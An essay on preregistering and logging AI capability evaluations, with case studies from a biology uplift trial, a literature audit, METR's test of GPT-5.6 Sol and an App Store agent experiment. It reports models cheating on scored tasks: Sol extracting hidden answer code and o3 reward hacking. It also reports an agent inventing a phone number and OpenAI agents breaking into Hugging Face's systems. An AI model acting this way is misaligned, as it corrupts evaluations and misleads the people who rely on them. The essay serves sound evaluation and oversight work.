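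Registration would help here even if p-hacking were not a concern, because an evaluator who fills in Vaccaro's template has to write down the temperature, output limit and prompt before she starts, and can copy them into her report afterwards. She also has to do extra work for which she may get no credit. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about which details they needed before they could use a result and which were merely helpful. The appendix to *Evaluation Cards* lists items for a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Such a study could establish which advance commitments evaluators would accept, and whether those who run the tests and those who rely on them want the same commitments.

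## AI studies compared with their plans

Published benchmark results rarely come with a plan, but some AI researchers have chosen an analysis, a scoring rule or a criterion for success before starting their studies. Readers of those studies can check what the researchers changed and whether they disclosed it, and can judge how much to trust the unplanned parts.

### A trial of AI help for novices

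*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone for eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

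Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants started work. They registered the detailed statistical plan later, but before *unblinding*, when the people running and analysing the trial learn who was in which group. Until then, only two coordinators on the staff knew. An independent statistician assigned the groups using public random numbers issued at times named in the registration, so outsiders can check that nobody rearranged the groups.

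Among several changes made before the unblinding, the later plan replaced the registered z-test for the main outcome with Fisher's exact test. The z-test relies on an approximation that breaks down when successes are rare, as they turned out to be, and Fisher's test doesn't need it. The change didn't affect the conclusion, since the final figures gave a p-value of 0.76 with Fisher's test and would have given about 0.64 with the z-test.

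The researchers also changed some of the standards participants had to meet. On the second day they added an easier standard that let people who had failed the warm-up task move on. After the last session they lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original value, because the supplies they had given out made the original mark unrealistic. They based the new mark on what their own staff could achieve.

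The researchers lowered the pass mark for part of the main outcome after the data were in. This would normally be alarming, but they didn't know which samples came from which group, so they could not have chosen a mark that favoured one of them. They might still have made the difference between the groups larger or smaller by accident. The article reports each change, when it was made and usually why.

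Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This registered result is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

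Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis. They fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks in the trial, including the warm-up and one later task. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks resemble one another, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that access helps at all is 85.5%.

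The article labels this analysis "post-hoc" in the abstract and in a section heading. The researchers tried four versions of the statistical model and chose one by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice among them matters little. The decision to pool the tasks matters more, because people with access to AI models had done better on four of the five tasks and pooling was bound to make that pattern more visible. For the three core tasks together, the registered analysis gives a ratio of 0.79 and the pooled model gives 1.32.

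The estimate of 1.42 is weak evidence that models help, because its interval includes no effect and the researchers chose the method after the registered one had shown no clear benefit. The upper limit is somewhat more reliable. Searching for a method that shows a benefit would tend to raise estimates, so it would not explain why the data make a large benefit unlikely. The registered comparison of the core tasks also has an upper limit of 2.62, although it measures something slightly different.

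One planned result in the same article is worded too confidently. On one individual task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). Both comparisons were planned, but so were comparisons on three other tasks, and the plan did not include a correction for the number of comparisons. Multiplying 0.025 by four to correct for the four tasks gives 0.10, which is not significant. The discussion section nevertheless states without qualification that the models improved performance on this task. The group with models also finished the task about six days sooner (p = 0.02), which also suggests that the models helped, but this result comes from the same people and so is not independent evidence.

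The team dropped the post-hoc label when it wrote for the public. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives a "best estimate" that uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the unplanned model, but it appears straight after the registered result with no mention of the difference. The summary also describes the success criteria as "pre-specified" without mentioning the amendments. The range is wide enough that few readers will be badly misled. Still, the summary gave the exploratory figure more prominence than a registered one instead of discounting it.

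### An audit of published AI evaluations

An audit of published articles can't separate researchers from their results in quite the same way the novices' trial did, because anyone can read the articles before writing the plan.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic studies of AI lag behind the best models. They used a language model to read the abstracts of 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding and other fields, and record which AI model each paper tested. They compared that model's score on a capability index with the score of the best model available at the time. The median paper tested a model 10 to 11 points behind the best one, depending on the version of the audit. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart.

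The researchers' plan is dated 18 April 2026 on the Open Science Framework, 17 days before the first version of the paper appeared on 5 May. Gringras had released the audit software on 16 April, so at least some of the study's tools existed before the plan. Because the plan came so soon before the paper, its date proves little about what the researchers knew when they wrote it.

The paper describes its three main deviations in a separate section and refers readers to a register for the rest. It also names registered analyses that the researchers never ran.

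| Change | Reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A model from DeepSeek read the papers instead of the registered one from OpenAI | Cost and coverage | Touches almost every figure |
| Two control variables left out of one test | Too much missing data for one, and the other duplicated information already in the test | Small, since the test found nothing either way |
| Full texts read as well as abstracts | To find test dates and settings | Gives a better measure of what authors disclose |
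| No comparison with the best affordable model | No record of past prices | Leaves a possible explanation of the gap untested |
| No comparison between models within the same paper | The plan asked for something the data could not provide | None |

In Lakens's classification, the last of these is an error in the plan. The researchers wanted to know whether papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models, but they had recorded one conclusion for each paper, so there was nothing to compare within a paper. The missing control variable is an easy case because the plan already had a rule for it. The researchers would use a variable only if they had it for at least 80% of papers, and they had this one for about 71%, so they left it out.

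The switch to DeepSeek's model is harder to judge. The reason was convenience rather than a flaw in the plan, since the new model cost about 7% as much per token. But the registered model had already classified the whole collection once, so the researchers could in principle have compared the two models' answers before switching. They argue that using the same model for every year can't create a trend over time, but this holds only if the model makes the same mistakes at the same rate in 2022 papers as in 2026 papers. The two researchers also checked its answers against papers they had coded by hand. When they disagreed with each other, another language model decided under the direction of one of them, which makes the check less independent.

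Adding a full-text analysis after registration improved the audit. The registered measure was the share of papers whose abstracts reported whether a model's reasoning mode was on, among papers that tested a model with such a mode. In the first version of the audit, this share was 3.2%, but authors seldom put settings in an abstract, so the low figure is weak evidence about their openness. In the full texts, the share was 21.2%. This unplanned figure is the better guide to how often authors disclose the setting, although the researchers could obtain full texts for only about a quarter of the papers. Both figures are far below the 50% that, according to the plan, would have counted as evidence against the researchers' thesis.

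The comparison with affordable models may be the most serious omission. Gringras and Salahshoor consider it plausible that university groups test old models because they can't pay for new ones. The registered comparison would have shown whether the lag remains when only models within a certain price range are counted. Leaving it out didn't distort any result, but the audit doesn't show how much of the lag is due to price.

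Two of the three tests that the plan calls confirmatory could hardly have failed, so registering them did not make them severe. In one, the researchers looked at papers that had tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, and asked whether the typical gap between the two was above zero. Selecting papers this way made every gap positive, and the researchers acknowledge that only the gap's size is informative. In another, they asked whether the median paper lagged behind the best model at all. No paper could be ahead of the best model, so the answer would have been no only if at least half of the papers had tested it. The third test, on whether negative papers used weaker models, could easily have failed, and it did.

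An unplanned check also corrected a registered analysis. The plan included a test of whether the gaps cluster around two values, and the result was highly significant. The researchers then noticed that 17% of the papers had a gap of exactly zero. Another 10.5% had a gap of exactly 12.63, mostly because those papers had tested GPT-3.5 while GPT-4 was the best model. These two values account for at least 92% of the test statistic, so the registered test had mostly detected that many papers used the same few models.

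### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes it is hard to decide what to count as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its collection of software tasks, intended to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the scorer treats runs with cheating.

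| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | It could have done the task honestly |

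Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, passes 40 by cheating and fails 20. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (40 out of 60) if the scorer discards the cheating runs. Its success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it would have succeeded honestly. The choice of treatment affects time horizons even more. The longest tasks in the collection take people about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range that METR can measure.

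METR had a rule in advance, as it describes its standard method as counting cheating as failure. It also reported the other two figures, and it considers none of the three a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An evaluator free to choose how to count cheating after the test could have ranked the model almost anywhere.

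A dated registration would have proved that the rule came before the results, so readers would not have to trust anyone's account of how the main figure was chosen. That would have been useful here because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but concedes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

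Registration would not have made 11.3 hours a good estimate of what the model can do. If the model could have completed many of the tasks honestly, the standard rule understates its ability, even if the rule was registered in advance. The right way to score a run also depends on which ability the claim is about. A run in which the model breaks into the scoring system is a failure at software engineering but may be a success at hacking.

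A scoring rule also doesn't give evaluators a way to find cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how its staff looked for cheating by an earlier OpenAI model, o3, on one set of tasks, starting with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run on those tasks and discovered far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Reading only the high-scoring runs does little harm if cheating counts as failure, since failed attempts score as failures anyway. But if the evaluator discards cheating runs, reading only the high-scoring ones leaves the failed attempts in the data and makes the score too low. A useful plan would therefore specify which transcripts to read and what counts as cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that evaluators who can't release their transcripts should at least describe how they reviewed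 them.

The wording of the task matters too. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, a participant found that o3 cheated in 10 out of 10 runs on one task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but after he added a sentence threatening disqualification, it cheated in 3 out of 10. Chance would rarely produce such a drop (p is about 0.003), even allowing for the other wording he tried, but the result covers one model on one task, and another language model judged which runs were cheating. If Sol responds in the same way, a different prompt could have changed its score under the same rule.

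METR concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. This was probably sensible, but the safety conclusion therefore rests mainly on evidence from outside the planned measurement.

### An app in the App Store

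Some evaluators do not try to set most of the procedure in advance. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for tests in which an AI agent attempts one long task, often in the real world, and people study its behaviour closely. Evaluators may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a test designed to keep out bots. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such work is easy to dismiss as unscientific because each evaluation usually has a sample of one.

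In their own first attempt, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Their main criterion for success was whether the app appeared in the store. They also planned to count the times a person had to help, separating unavoidable help from help that reflected a weakness of the agent. Before the real attempt, they did two dry runs without submitting an app and fixed the faults they found.

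The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple accepted it ten days later. People intervened five times. Apple's rules or technical problems required four of the interventions, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it had been given. One of the four followed a crash of the agent's scaffold, which the researchers blamed on the infrastructure. They describe this as a judgement call, so a reader who disagrees can count two avoidable interventions instead of one.

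The researchers found the most interesting behaviour by reading the logs. While filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a telephone number instead of asking for help. The researchers had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the number. Nobody expected this behaviour, so nobody could have registered a test for it. One such event shows that the agent sometimes invents information, but not how often.

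The main result, that the agent got an app published with a little help, rests on acceptance by Apple, which had no stake in the experiment. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. Apple's approval is also a loose check on quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing. The success is somewhat less surprising because the researchers had rehearsed most of the task in two dry runs.

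Kapoor and colleagues call their result "a single data point", say that it can't rank models, and have released the full logs. They still warned Apple, four weeks before publication, that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. That warning didn't require a larger study, because it was enough to know that an agent can submit an app once.

Their advice to other evaluators includes stating which ability they are testing, recording every intervention, publishing logs and reporting costs, but not registering a plan. An evaluator could do that with little effort by writing a dated note of the success criterion and the rule for classifying interventions before the agent starts. A rule that mentioned crashes would have settled in advance which of the two categories the crash belonged to.

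### How the researchers used the word "exploratory"

Hong and colleagues call their comparisons between subgroups "exploratory", although they had specified nearly all of them before unblinding. They use "post-hoc" for the pooled model. Gringras and Salahshoor likewise put several registered analyses under the heading "exploratory", by which they mean that they make no claim about error rates. Readers of either study cannot tell from the word "exploratory" whether the researchers planned an analysis, and if they discounted everything with that label, they would discount some analyses that followed the plan exactly.

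In one case, however, the word "exploratory" did signal a less reliable result. The April 2026 abstract of *Frontier Lag* includes an exploratory estimate that publication delays explain about a quarter of the gap. A later version says the data do not allow such a calculation.

Neither METR nor Kapoor and colleagues use the label, but both state what they did and which conclusions they think it supports. Readers learn more from this than they would from a heading. The trial's "post-hoc" label was equally clear, but it was missing from the public summary, where most people who act on such findings would have seen it.

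Four studies cannot show how evaluators usually behave. Readers can compare these results with the plans because the researchers documented their choices unusually well, and less careful teams may use the label "exploratory" quite differently. In these four studies, there is little sign that the label caused anyone to ignore a finding.

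## A registered core test followed by logged elicitation

Evaluators can combine the practices described so far in a single design. They first run a registered test, then change the set-up freely while keeping a log, and finally measure the best configuration on unused tasks. The version here is an illustration and uses an invented example.

### The steps

1. Register the claim under test, the core tasks, the starting configuration, the scoring, the rules for broken runs and the threshold for a decision. Set the held-out tasks aside unopened.
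2. Run the core tasks once, as registered, and freeze the result.
3. Elicit on the tuning set, with a log entry for every change. Each entry gives the time, the change, the reason for it, the results the evaluators had already seen, the number of runs and the effect.
4. Fix the best configuration in a second dated entry.
5. Run that configuration once on the held-out set.
6. Report all the results side by side, together with the deviation log.

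After step 2, the evaluators can use the core tasks as the tuning set, because they won't use them for measurement again. This helps when good tasks are scarce.

The rules for broken runs keep most repairs out of the core test. The evaluators might rerun a task once if the test computer crashes, but count refusals and unreadable answers as failures and try to fix them in step 3. The core score may then be far too low, as it was in the chemistry test. That does little harm as long as nobody treats the score as an upper limit on what the model can do.

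*LuthorSQL* (2026), which presents a language model that turns questions into database queries, gives a small example of the second dated entry. After two rounds of tuning one evening, its authors registered a final configuration at 19:18 and recorded the first result from it at 19:27.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the whole design in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. They tested whether an AI research agent's result depended on the experiments it had run. They gave fresh agents the same model, budget and starting information, but withheld the first agent's experimental record, and checked whether any reached the same score. The registration fixes the tools, the budget and the rules for stopping and for selecting the final output. The output is selected before anyone reveals the scores on the sealed test.

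In each of two audits on real data, none of 96 fresh agents reached the target, so with 99% confidence a fresh agent's chance of reaching it is below about 4.7%. Ning and colleagues also allow a verdict of "inconclusive", which they returned on one part of an audit in which they could analyse only 59 of 60 planned comparisons. They ran these audits themselves, which shows that the procedure is workable, but no outside body has yet had to enforce it.

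### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards before it releases any model that can solve at least 50% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. An outside team of three people has 90 such tasks. They pick 30 at random as the held-out set and use the other 60 as the core.

They register the claim that "with the best configuration that three people can find in three weeks, the model solves at least half of the tasks of this kind." The core test alone can't settle this claim because it uses only the search's starting configuration.

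They also register how they will read the held-out result. They will calculate a 95% confidence interval and treat the question as settled only if the whole interval lies on one side of 50%. With 30 tasks, that gives a simple rule:

- 9 or fewer successes: below the threshold
- 10 to 20 successes: undecided
- 21 or more successes: above the threshold.

A model with a true success rate of 50% has about a 2% chance of solving 9 tasks or fewer, so the team would rarely clear a model that had reached the threshold. But a model with a true rate of 30% would end up undecided about 41% of the time. A larger held-out set would reduce that figure but leave fewer tasks for the core.

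The model solves 18 of the 60 core tasks, or 30% (95% interval 20–43%). The team freezes this result, reads the transcripts and tries 20 configurations. These are some rows from the log:

| No. | Time | Change | Reason | Results already seen | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 2, 10:15 | Allow 10 minutes per command instead of 1 | Network scans timed out in 9 runs | Core score and transcripts | 60 | 18 → 24 solved; kept |
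| 4 | Day 5, 16:40 | Ask for a written plan before the first command | The model repeated failed commands in 12 runs | Core, configurations 1–3 | 60 | 24 → 23; dropped |
| 12 | Day 11, 09:20 | Raise the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens | 14 runs stopped at the limit | Core, configurations 1–11 | 60 | 28 → 33; kept |
| 20 | Day 17, 14:05 | Add a second copy of the model to check answers | The model submitted wrong flags in 6 runs | Core, configurations 1–19 | 60 | 33 → 31; dropped |
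| – | Day 18, 17:30 | Fix configuration 12 as final | Best score; registered rule to stop after 8 changes without a gain | Core, all 20 configurations, nothing from the held-out set | 0 | None |

Readers can use the column for results already seen to judge how far each choice could have depended on the outcome. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how changes in the evaluation alter the ranking of models, uses the same idea. Its plan, frozen on 3 October 2026, states that one set of training runs would include three already completed and ten new ones, so a suspicious reader can exclude the first three.

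On the held-out set, the model solves 14 of the 30 tasks under configuration 12, or 47% (95% interval 30–64%). The team reports all results in one table and labels each one with the claim it supports. The table includes a server that the model broke into only under configuration 16.

| Result | Figure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Core test | 18 of 60 (30%; interval 20–43%) | Registered measurement of the starting configuration. Not a limit on the model's ability. |
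| Best of 20 configurations on the tuning set | 33 of 60 (55%) | Highest of 20 scores on the tasks used for choosing. Not an estimate of the success rate. |
| Configuration 12 on the held-out set | 14 of 30 (47%; interval 30–64%) | Fresh measurement of a configuration found by searching. Basis for the threshold decision. |
| Server 37 | Broken into once, then again from a clean start | Verified success. The model has done this. |
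| 50% threshold | Undecided | Safeguards apply until further tests settle the question. |

Judged by the core test alone, the model is below the threshold, since the test's whole interval lies under 50%. That result is accurate, but it covers only one configuration, and the developer's promise is about what the model can do. The tuning score would put the model past the threshold, but it is the best of 20 scores, which tends to be inflated. The held-out score avoids that inflation, but its interval includes 50%, so it doesn't settle the question either.

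The held-out result is confirmatory in the usual sense, because the team fixed the configuration, the scoring and the decision rule before anyone ran those tasks. Labelling everything after the core "exploratory" would have given the team's best evidence about the threshold the label that readers are most likely to discount.

More testing may not settle the matter soon. If the true rate is 47%, the margin of error has to fall below 3 points before the interval excludes 50%, which takes about

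1.96² × 0.47 × 0.53 / 0.03² ≈ 1,060 tasks.

The team therefore needs a rule for what to do when the result is undecided. A precautionary rule treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold, so the developer adds the safeguards. If the developer thinks the safeguards are unnecessary, it can pay for more tests. Some models below the threshold will get safeguards they don't need, which is acceptable if missing a dangerous capability would be much worse.

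The developer could abuse this by repeating the procedure with new held-out sets until the model passes on one of them. A model exactly at the threshold would have about a 19% chance of being falsely cleared at least once in ten repetitions. Ning and colleagues guard against this by setting a total allowance for errors in advance and deducting from it for every audit started, including unfinished ones.

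The rise from 30% to 47% doesn't prove that elicitation helped, because the two sets contain different tasks, and luck alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. For a fairer comparison, the team could also register a run of the starting configuration on the held-out tasks. The results also don't generalize far beyond this kind of task. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested.

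The labels are mainly for readers who won't study the log. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. The researchers' public tool has a summary mode for them, which turns missing settings into sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Much of the same information belongs in a developer's own report on a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it report which results would rule a capability in or out, how the evaluators elicited the model's performance and how many runs they made. They also state what would falsify the report's conclusions and whether anyone registered those conditions in advance.

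### Registration as a minimum

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes an argument about ordinary research that also supports this design. In his blog post *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling*, he responds to a correspondent who feared that Alexander Fleming would never have noticed the penicillin mould if he had registered his study. Gelman replies that a plan lists what the researcher will do and doesn't stop her from doing more, so Fleming could have carried out his plan and kept looking at his dishes. He adds that a researcher registers "an" exact model, not "the" exact model, and is free to fit others once she has seen the data.

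In the worked example, the core test is the minimum that the team must run and report whatever happens next, so the team can't quietly drop a result it dislikes. Gelman also thinks that planning helps creativity, because researchers who have already settled on a sensible default can spend their effort on new ideas. He is also clear that registering a bad design doesn't make it good.

Even so, people sometimes treat the plan as a limit on what they can analyze. A journal editor who commented on Gelman's post had seen authors insist on an incorrect analysis because they had registered it, or resist requests for a different one. A developer could likewise quote the registered 30% and dismiss all later results. The team can prevent this by stating in the registration that the held-out result, not the core result, will decide the threshold question.

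### Short access and cost

The example needs 60 core runs, 1,200 tuning runs and 30 held-out runs. These would cost about $12,900 at the average of about $10 per attempt that UK AISI reported for its hacking tasks. A team that elicits thoroughly would pay for most of these runs anyway, and the held-out runs add only $300. The larger burdens are staff time, including time spent on the plan and the log, and having tasks that the team can't use for tuning.

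Access is harder to get. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's first o1 models, and investigators have sometimes had less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the original plan was for two days, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits.

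Evaluators could not try 20 configurations one after another under such conditions, but they can write the plan before access begins and reuse most of it for each new model. They can also register a cut-off, such as fixing the best configuration on day 8 of 10 and keeping the last two days for the held-out run. If access ends early, they can still report the core and the log under the label "search incomplete". That report would support a claim about what the model has done, but not an all-clear.

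Extra computing power might partly make up for lost days, because a team could run several configurations at once. Goyal and colleagues studied such trade-offs by training small neural networks to act as auditors. More queries and computing power mattered more than access to a model's internal workings when the auditors estimated how differently it treats two groups of people, but access was decisive when they had to spot falsified responses. The study didn't cover elicitation, where someone still has to work out from the transcripts what to change next.

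Sometimes outsiders can't run the tests themselves. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case in which outside assessors reviewed the company's methods and evidence instead. The design could still work there if the assessors kept the registration and the held-out tasks while the developer ran the tests.

### Sealed registrations

If evaluators publish a detailed plan in advance, a developer can train its model to do well, or badly, on that test. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars. Publishing the tasks themselves would be worse. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), notes that developers can use released test questions to generate similar training material. It concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce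 the risk substantially.

Evaluators can instead seal the registration by keeping the plan private and publishing its *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. When the evaluators release the plan after the test, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan is unchanged.

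Cryptographers use a stricter version, called a *commitment*. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it has to be hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that its owner can't later pass off a different file as the original. A plain hash may not hide enough. A developer that knows the whole plan except the threshold can hash the plan with each whole percentage from 1 to 100 and see which hash matches. The evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

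Some researchers already work this way. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of flaws in tests of anomaly-detection software, deposited hashes of its files with the Open Science Framework at four points between 13 and 16 October 2026. The first fixed the plan, the next two preceded particular analyses, and the last recorded the results. The entries stayed private until the paper appeared. Readers can now check the released plan against the first entry, but they depend on the authors' private records for changes made between entries. Evaluators who run a registered core test followed by logged elicitation could deposit a hash after registration, after the core test, when they fix the final configuration, and at the end.

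A hash proves nothing about timing unless someone independent dates it. *LuthorSQL* kept its hashes in its own repository and saved its first registration there together with its results. It discloses this and plans to use an external registry in future. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used a service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Such a record shows that the file existed by the recorded time. For three steps of that study, the recorded time was 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the study's own logs show that the plan came first. Evaluators can avoid this problem by waiting for the record to be confirmed before they start a run. They can also use a commercial authority that signs the hash together with the time, which *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) describes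 alongside the blockchain method.

Small mistakes can invalidate the check. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project in which a sealed file contained its own time stamps, so the working copy no longer matched the registered hash. The fix was to move details that change, such as time stamps, into a separate file outside the seal.

Sealing also lets an evaluator cheat, because she could seal ten plans with different thresholds and later open whichever suits her. A registry could prevent this by listing every hash she submits and requiring her to open all the plans by a set date. Secrecy protects the held-out tasks only until their first use. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the tasks as they arrive, so the evaluators should treat them as exposed afterwards.

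### Gaps in the log

Evaluators could leave out configurations that failed, or ones that made the model look more capable than their client would like. Software can make this harder by creating a numbered record when each run starts, before anyone knows the outcome. In the example, readers could compare the 20 tuning entries with the records of 1,200 runs. If the team had deleted a configuration, 60 run numbers would be missing.

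*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) shows how to link a run to its plan. Its decision rules were saved at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026, and the run started 18 seconds later. The program wrote the rules' version number at the top of the run's log and confirmed that the files contained no unsaved changes. The paper also declared that any unreported deviation would invalidate the test. An earlier series was less strict, because its rules were drafted while the run was under way, though before any results were read.

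An evaluator can still run tests on another computer with the recording switched off. Ning and colleagues propose checking the evaluator's log against the model provider's records, which an outside evaluator can't easily alter. This would expose missing runs or a substituted model. But when a developer tests its own model, it controls both sets of records, so an independent body would have to receive copies as the runs take place. Automatic records also don't capture why someone made a change or what they had already seen, so the team has to write that down. Storing the held-out tasks where every attempt to open them is recorded can reduce the need to trust the team's account.

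### Hazardous details

Publishing a full log of successful elicitation could help criminals, since the entry with the largest gain may contain the most useful instructions. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who have to fix the problem. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive material out of the public report, give it to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party.

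Most of the log can still be published. The public version can keep the times, the results already seen, the number of runs and the effects, and replace the rest with a phrase such as "prompt reworded, details withheld". Readers can still see how widely the team searched and how much the score rose. They can't tell whether a prompt gave away part of the answer, so the third party has to check this and report what it finds. If the team publishes a hash of the full log, the third party can confirm that it received the complete version.

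### Who holds the registration

A developer that pays for an evaluation or controls access to the model can influence the report. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens.

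Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced their judgement calls in drafting the report.

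On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside assessors, including the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism rests on Apollo's own announcement.

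The developer doesn't need to hold the registration, whatever the terms of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors specify their questions, metrics and success criteria before they know the results. They could file a hash of that plan with an outside registry before access begins. A properly made commitment reveals nothing confidential, so the developer has little reason to object. A government institute could keep the plan itself and the held-out tasks, much as Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to hold the sealed test. If the auditors hash each section of the plan separately, the developer can redact one section and readers can still check the others.

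An independent holder can't make a developer grant enough time or supply the right version of the model. If the developer ends access after the team has tested 6 of its 20 registered configurations, readers can still see how much of the search is missing. But registration doesn't help if the developer quietly supplies a weaker model, and evaluators who see only the model's answers may not notice.
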